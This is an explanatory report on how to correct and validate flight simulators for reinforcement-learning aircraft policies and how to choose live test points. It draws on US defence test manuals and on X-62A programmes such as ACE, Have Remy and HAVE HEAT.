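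Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter, which had to hover and to circle a point with its nose facing inwards. In one hovering test, they added a control delay that the fitted model couldn't represent. Repeated fitting eventually performed well with all three exploration distributions they tried, while in each hovering test, fitting once worked well with only one. An older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off.

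The hovering test without delay took 50 rounds of 100 transitions each. Seventeen thirty-second flights would record about 5,000 transitions too, though successive steps in a flight carry less information than separate samples. Fifty rounds of retraining and flying would be much harder to arrange, and a programme with 20 live runs might manage two or three rounds.

Swift's developers found that a second round of corrections changed the policy little. They corrected the simulator again using live runs of the retrained policy, then trained a third version. In simulation, the second and third versions differed by 0.09 metres in their distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 seconds in lap time. A few rounds may therefore be enough when the course is fixed, but a missile-evasion policy has more ways to change its behaviour.

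### Does a local correction make the simulator worse elsewhere?

Correcting the simulator in one region can make it worse in another if both depend on the same parameter. Suppose the true drag is 10 percent higher than simulated in hard turns and exactly right everywhere else, and the simulator has a single drag coefficient. Fitting it to turns alone raises drag by 10 percent everywhere, which corrects the turns but makes the rest of the flight wrong. If half the data come from other regions and all the data are equally informative, least squares raises drag by 5 percent, which leaves both regions wrong by about 5 percent. If only a tenth come from elsewhere, drag rises by 9 percent, which leaves the turns wrong by about 1 percent and the other regions by 9 percent. This is why Ross and Bagnell insist on an even split. But no split can remove the error while the simulator has a single coefficient,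 so the engineers need an equation in which drag depends on how hard the aircraft is turning.

*ASAP* reports two corrections that reduced replay error but made retrained policies less accurate on some motions. Fitting physical parameters reduced the replay error slightly, but on the hardest motions in the second simulator, policies retrained with those parameters had an average position error of 165 millimetres, compared with 148 without any correction. Adding a learned residual to the next state reduced the one-second replay error by 16 percent, but on motions of medium difficulty, it raised the retrained policies' position error from 114 to 151 millimetres and lowered their success rate from 100 to 83 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute the residual's problems to overfitting, with errors that build up over time. The retrained policies may also have moved into states where the correction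 was wrong, but the published results don't separate these causes.

The action correction avoided most of this damage and improved the live pose it had not been fitted to. So the objection doesn't rule out local corrections, but it does mean a smaller replay error is weak evidence of a better simulator. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied clip length. Corrections trained on 1.5-second clips reproduced recorded motions best, while those trained on one-second clips produced the best policies.

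Engineers can limit the damage by penalising large changes. Sobanbabu and colleagues penalise moving parameters far from their starting values, much as SimOpt limits each shift. Engineers can also check for damage after every correction by repeating the replay on all earlier live data and comparing the error in each region before and after. This requires no new flights. Live points from a fixed test matrix are particularly useful for this check because they include regions the policy rarely visits. Engineers can then use the ranking by added loss to judge whether an improvement in the turn is worth a slightly worse dive.

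### Which live evidence survives retraining?

A logged transition records what the real aircraft did from a certain state under a certain action. Changing the policy doesn't change that, so engineers can use old transitions, including those from manoeuvres a pilot flew by hand, to check or correct any later simulator. Old transitions are no longer valid evidence if the aircraft itself changes, for example through a new engine or new software between the policy and the control surfaces.

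Old transitions help only at the states the new policy reaches and for the actions it takes there. If the old policy always pulled at a certain height and speed, its data are of little use for predicting what happens when a new policy pushes there. Engineers should therefore simulate the new policy and measure the share of time it spends in combinations of state and action that several live runs have covered. If that share is 82 percent, the next live test points should come from the other 18 percent.

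Results for whole runs don't carry over to a new version of the policy. Failure counts, average scores, shares of time in each region and run-level correlations describe the policy that produced them, so twenty-four runs of the old version without a failure put no limit on the new version's failure rate. Reweighting the old runs doesn't help much, because if both policies are deterministic, any run in which the new one would have acted differently even once gets a weight of zero.

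If engineers correct the simulator without changing the policy, all the policy's live results remain valid, so the engineers need to rerun only the simulations.

### Why validation needs separate runs

The Pentagon's rule against validating a model with the data used to fit it makes sense even when the simulator's equations are right. Suppose engineers fit five parameters of a correctly specified linear model to 20 independent live results. The average squared mismatch is expected to be 75 percent of the noise variance on those 20 results, but 125 percent on 20 new results from the same conditions. Validating with the original data would therefore make the root-mean-square mismatch look 23 percent smaller than it is on new flights.

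Flexible corrections can hide more error when they are tested on the data used to fit them. A residual model that used only the nearest recorded point would reproduce its own data perfectly, however badly it predicted the next flight. Errors in different parameters can also offset each other. For example, a simulator with too much thrust and too much drag will keep passing if every check uses flights at constant speed. Validation should therefore use new runs that include the manoeuvres the policy relies on.

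Engineers have to validate the simulator on whole runs, and preferably whole sorties, that they did not use to fit it. If they fit it to every other step of a flight and validate it on the steps in between, each validation step is almost identical to the fitted steps on either side. The 800 to 1,000 points used for Swift's dynamics correction came from only three runs, so holding out a fifth of the points would have been a much weaker test than holding out one run.

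*Cross-validation*, which rotates which runs are held out, is a good way to choose between corrections when data are scarce. But once engineers have used the scores to choose a correction and refitted it to all the runs, no independent run is left to test the final simulator.

Manoeuvres for calibration should come first, followed by correcting the simulator, retraining the policy and freezing it, with the validation runs last. Otherwise the validation runs would test the simulator at states an older policy reached. If engineers use validation runs to correct an error, those runs become calibration data, and the next version of the simulator needs new validation runs. A team with 24 live runs might use eight for calibration and eight for a first validation that fails, leaving eight for a second attempt. If it also retrained the policy after the first attempt, only the last eight runs would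 count towards the new policy's failure rate. Even if all eight succeeded, that rate could be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence.

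## What do US defence rules and flight programmes do now?

The rule against validating a simulator with the data used to fit it comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which governs simulators in operational and live-fire testing. Parts of the manual favour a fixed test matrix, while others would allow live test points drawn from the states a policy visits. The teams that fly AI software on the X-62A have publicly described their flights, but apparently not how they chose their test points.

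### When a simulator needs accreditation

Operational testing checks whether a military system works under realistic conditions. The manual applies when testers want to use simulated results in place of live data that the evaluation requires. The organisation that runs the operational test decides whether to accredit the simulator for that use. In major programmes, it normally has to decide before the simulated runs that will count towards the evaluation.

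A team probably doesn't need accreditation for its simulator if it uses the simulator only to choose live test points and judges the policy on live results alone. A strict reviewer could disagree, because the manual also covers simulators that "support the delivery" of official results. A team clearly needs accreditation if it wants to add thousands of simulated runs to the evidence from 24 live ones.

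The same rules apply to models of threats and targets, so a virtual missile needs validation as much as the aircraft model does. Flights against the virtual missile can't validate it. When live data are scarce, testers may break a simulator into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. A team could then check the missile model against data from real missile firings and the aircraft model against data from the aircraft's flights.

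### What favours a fixed matrix

The manual requires live and simulated tests to have matching conditions that cover as much as possible of the operational space, the range of conditions in which the military will use the system. Programmes must plan these tests with experimental design, and the only example the manual names is space-filling designs. They should also collect live data so that the simulator extrapolates as little as possible. The simulator might not be accredited for conditions with no live data.

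Reviewers can easily check that a matrix meets these requirements, because they can see before the first flight which conditions have live points and which don't. Points drawn from visited states leave gaps in states the policy rarely reaches, and the team would have to justify each gap.

The schedule also gives planners a reason to choose test points they can identify early. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must receive the final validation plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official simulated runs. If engineers keep updating the policy, a list of the states it visits could be out of date by then.

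### What leaves room for visited states

A simulator is accredited for a stated use in a stated region of the operating conditions, and the manual allows for a simulator that is valid in some conditions and not in others. Suppose the stated use is to predict how often one frozen policy survives a given mix of missile attacks. The simulator then has to be accurate in the states that policy reaches, and its accuracy elsewhere matters much less. The resulting accreditation is narrow, so if an update sends the aircraft into other states, the team has to review whether the earlier validation still applies.

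The manual also requires live data to be directly comparable with the official simulated runs. If those runs start from conditions drawn at random from the scenario mix, the most direct comparison is with live runs drawn from the same mix. Testers may compare measurements taken at a particular time, so a team could compare the aircraft's height twelve seconds into a run as well as whether it survived.

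The plan must list the specific points that testers will simulate, but for live data it need only describe a method of varying the conditions. A team could therefore submit a sampling rule in advance, stating the scenario mix, the groups of runs and the number of live runs in each group. It could then apply the rule to the final policy shortly before flying. Reviewers might still ask for a list of specific live points.

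Programmes must follow a "predict, live test, refine" loop, using live results to improve the simulator. This gives a team a good reason to use its next flights to test the states where the last predictions failed.

### Two ways to measure extrapolation

Both sides can cite the instruction to minimise extrapolation. In an invented example, the operational space runs from 1,000 to 11,000 metres in height, and the policy spends 80 percent of its time below 3,000 metres. The team has ten live points, each at one height, and spaces them evenly within each of two bands, below and above 3,000 metres. The table shows how far the simulator must extrapolate, measured as the distance in height to the nearest live point.

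| Placement | Points below 3,000 m | Points above 3,000 m | Average distance, weighted by the policy's time | Largest distance at any height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all heights | 2 | 8 | 250 m | 500 m |
| Half in each band | 5 | 5 | 160 m | 800 m |
| In proportion to visits | 8 | 2 | 230 m | 2,000 m |

A reviewer concerned about the worst gap will choose the even layout, while one concerned about the gap where the policy usually flies will put half the points in each band. Strict proportion to visits is worse than an even split on both measures, because it leaves only two points at height, with very long gaps where the policy still spends a fifth of its time.

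The manual also requires enough data, which favours testing fewer regions. Programmes have to calculate in advance how many runs they need, usually with a power analysis. If the differences between live and simulated missile distances have a standard deviation of 10 metres, 24 matched pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average error of 6 metres. With only six pairs in a region, the average error there would have to be about 14 metres to have the same chance of being detected. A single pair in each of 24 regions gives almost no information about any one of them.

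A reviewer may also object that the validation is circular because the visited states come from the simulator being tested. This is a fair objection to a plan that flight-tests only the states the policy reaches in simulation. The objection is much weaker against the stratified plan described earlier, which draws its starting points from the scenario mix and weights the results.

On balance, the text doesn't forbid drawing test points from visited states, but a plan that used only those points would be hard to defend unless the stated use were equally narrow. Spreading points over the operational space, and adding more where the frozen policy spends its time, satisfies more of the requirements than either method alone.

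### The AI manual leaves out reinforcement learning

A second manual of the same date, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. The simulation manual has no such exclusion, so a simulator used to evaluate a reinforcement-learning policy still needs accreditation if its results are to replace live data.

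The AI manual's procedures rely on datasets, which helps explain the exclusion. Testers hold back an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. They can judge whether their tests are adequate by measuring how closely the test data resemble the operational environment.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset of this kind. Testers can hide starting conditions from the developers, but they can't choose the states that follow. A team could adapt the idea to measure test adequacy by comparing the distribution of states reached in its live tests with the distribution it expects in service, although the manual doesn't propose this.

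Other parts of the AI manual would support a mixed plan if a later edition covered such policies. Those parts require test organisations to gather evidence across the full operational space, and to identify and prioritise test cases in which the environment could push a system outside its expected limits.

*War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) describes a new manual in this series, 5000.103, which covers cyber testing and is separate from the two above. Testers should check for later changes to the December 2024 texts before relying on their exact wording.

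### The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems

According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The department's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is therefore advice. It covers developmental testing, done while engineers are still improving a system, and comes closer than the manuals to basing the choice of tests on what the software does.

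The guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. These conditions include weather, terrain, other traffic, threats and teammates, and their combinations can number in the billions or trillions. For simulation, the guidebook calls this range the "state space", by which it means the conditions a system may meet, not the successive states within a run. Neither the definition of coverage nor the advice on test design mentions how often a particular policy reaches each state.

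The recommended process still uses simulated behaviour to decide where to test:

1. Run large batches of tests in fast, simplified simulations.
2. Remove the conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily.
3. Use accurate, expensive tests on the conditions that remain, which the guidebook calls "maximum value" conditions.
4. If these tests disagree with the large batches, find and repair the fault in the model, then rerun the batches.
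5. Repeat with more of the system or a wider range of conditions.

This method selects conditions by how much a test would reveal, while sampling from visited states selects them by how often the policy is there. Removing conditions that look easy in simulation is risky for a simulation-trained policy, because training tends to favour actions that the simulator overrates. For example, suppose half of all runs look easy in simulation, but the real aircraft fails in 10 percent of them. A team that flew 24 runs in proportion to the scenario mix would fly 12 in these conditions and have a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one failure there, while a team that removed the conditions would see none of these failures.

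As a partial remedy, the guidebook advises testers to confirm large-batch results by running identical tests in a small, accurate set, much like the paired runs described earlier. It also advises comparing the variability of live and simulated results as well as their averages. Applying these checks to a few live runs in apparently easy conditions would guard against false confidence there.

### Sequential tests and surrogate models

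The guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which each test builds on earlier results, and Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with new data. For a simulation-trained policy, the prior knowledge would come mostly from the simulator, so the team has to decide how much to trust it.

Suppose a simulator predicts a 2 percent failure rate and the aircraft then fails in three of 24 live runs, or 12.5 percent. If the team gives the simulator's prediction the weight of 50 live runs, the combined estimate is (1 + 3)/(50 + 24), or 5.4 percent. With a weight of 500 runs, the estimate is (10 + 3)/(500 + 24), or 2.5 percent, so the live failures barely change the simulator's prediction. The advice on Bayesian methods includes no rule for setting this weight. A team should set it before flying and report the live result separately.

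A *surrogate model* is a simple statistical model that imitates a slower simulator. Testers run the simulator at selected points, fit the surrogate to the results, and use it to predict the results at other points. The guidebook suggests dividing a large simulator into parts, fitting a surrogate to each, and linking the surrogates. It warns about overfitting and about using many inputs, because the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten inputs with three levels each give 59,049 combinations.

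Surrogates can help testers choose live points. Testers can use them to estimate how much each possible live test would improve their knowledge of the system's performance, and to analyse live and simulated data together to find where the simulator departs from reality. But a surrogate fitted to a policy's simulated runs approximates both the simulator and that version of the policy, so the team has to refit it after each policy update. Its agreement with the simulator is also not evidence of how the aircraft will behave.

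The guidebook includes boundary search as one of its methods, describing it as an efficient way to explore large test spaces. The guidebook also says that programmes need less evidence for certification if the vehicle carries a validated runtime assurance monitor. The monitor prevents the policy from entering some states, so testers should run it in the simulator when they count how often the policy visits each state. Otherwise they may plan live tests for states that the aircraft can't reach in service.

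### The first AI dogfights

The X-62A flights show how much of this practice outsiders can see. They were part of research and test-school projects, so the accreditation rules for acquisition programmes probably didn't apply to them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. In August 2020, ACE contractors' agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, four organisations flew their algorithms on the X-62A with a safety pilot on board. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI flight tests that month, including ACE's close-range dogfights and flights for AFRL's own programme, in which agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range.

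In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron says that each flight included many test points, with varied starting conditions and simulated opponents and weapons. The team therefore varied the starting conditions on purpose, but Hefron does not say whether it took them from a matrix, drew them at random or based them on the policies' behaviour. He also reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were, how large they were or where in the flights they occurred.

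The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) dates the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI-controlled aircraft to 2023. Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the USAF Test Pilot School, says in AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team showed such flights can happen safely and responsibly. This is important for planning live tests of a trained policy, but it doesn't show how well the simulator predicted the fights.

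### Have Remy

Participants in Have Remy, the missile-evasion project used as the main example here, have given the fullest public account of how an X-62A team went from simulation to flight. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and moved the best performers from low- to medium- and then high-fidelity simulations. Test Pilot School students then watched from a simulator cockpit as the agents performed the manoeuvres the students expected to see in flight. At least five agents reached the live flights in late 2025.

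This method selects policies, and it has the same bias as picking the manoeuvre that looks best in simulation. If the simulator's scores for 36 equally good agents had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the five highest-scoring agents would look about 8 points better than they are. Moving agents through several simulators reduces this bias if the simulators have different errors, but not if all three share the same aerodynamic or missile model.

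Much less is public about how the team selected live test points. The crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, so the team must have prepared a set of scenarios before take-off. The published accounts don't cover how the team picked those scenarios or whether the agents' simulated runs influenced the choice. Lockheed Martin's total of over 100 test points averages roughly 17 per flight.

The participants judged the project by whether the agents' behaviour carried over from simulation to the aircraft. They didn't expect the agents to escape every missile, because some scenarios made escape impossible. Capt. Young Wu, 1st Lt. James Wang and Lockheed Martin's Matthew Beard told Aerospace America that the transfer worked. OJ Sanchez, who heads Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, told reporters that the jet responded in a "tactically appropriate way", according to Defense One. These accounts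 are first-hand, but they come from people who built or flew the system, and they include no survival rate from live flights or measure of how closely the flights matched simulation.

The students gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms that, according to Lockheed Martin, measure how closely an agent's real flight reproduces its simulated performance. The algorithms could compare the two state by state, as a tester needs, or give a single similarity score for the whole flight. The company hasn't said which quantities the algorithms compare, what they found, or how large a difference would count as a mismatch.

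The company also says that its engineers could recreate the agents' live behaviour in simulation, which helped them debug and update the software. This is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than a prediction made before the flight, because the engineers may have adjusted the simulation until it matched the flight. If they updated agents between flights, the 100 test points may also be spread over more versions than there were agents (five or more), with fewer points for each version.

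### HAVE HEAT

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin replaced part of the simulation with real equipment in a project called HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor pod on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet and fed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A to intercept the T-38. A year earlier, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* had listed the lack of real-world sensors among the X-62A's limitations.

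A live target can expose errors that the virtual missile in Have Remy could not. The T-38 is a real aircraft, and the sensor has real noise, delays and lost tracks. If the agent behaves differently than it did in simulation, the cause may be the model of the X-62A, the target or the sensor, so testers need recordings of all three to tell which.

The published figure is 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, or about 3.4 per flight, which is a fifth of Have Remy's rate. A real target has to fly back into position for every run, which may explain part of the difference. At 3.4 intercepts per flight, 24 live test points would take about seven flights.

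The figure of 27 intercepts comes from Lockheed Martin, which calls them successful but doesn't give the number of attempts. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes the intercepts but doesn't count them. If there were 27 attempts and all succeeded, and they were independent runs of one agent, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. If there were 30 attempts and three failed, it could be as high as 24 percent. Lockheed Martin refers to "agents" in the plural, so these limits may not apply to any single version.

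A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous vehicle within limits set by its users. Such rules affect the choice of test points because they change which states a policy can reach.

### What the programmes have published

| Flights | Published amount of testing | Opponent or target | Published comparison with simulation |
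|---|---|---|---|
| ACE and AFRL, December 2022 | 12 flight tests | Simulated | "Some differences", no figures |
| Have Remy, late 2025 | Over 100 test points in about six flights | Simulated missile | Participants say behaviour transferred, no figures |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Live T-38 | None in the announcements |

We found no public paper that explains how the X-62A teams chose their live test points, and none that compares their simulated and live runs. The teams may well have unpublished methods and data, since much of this work is sensitive and HAVE HEAT used classified sensor data. Wang told Aerospace America that Have Remy set technical standards for training and evaluating AI agents, and that the team has already passed them on to other programmes. The Air Force planned a first X-62 research symposium for August 2026.

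Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the teams used a matrix, sampled from the states their agents visited, or relied on experienced pilots' judgement. The flights show that a trained policy can control a fighter over a range of starting conditions, but they provide no public evidence for or against any method of choosing those conditions.
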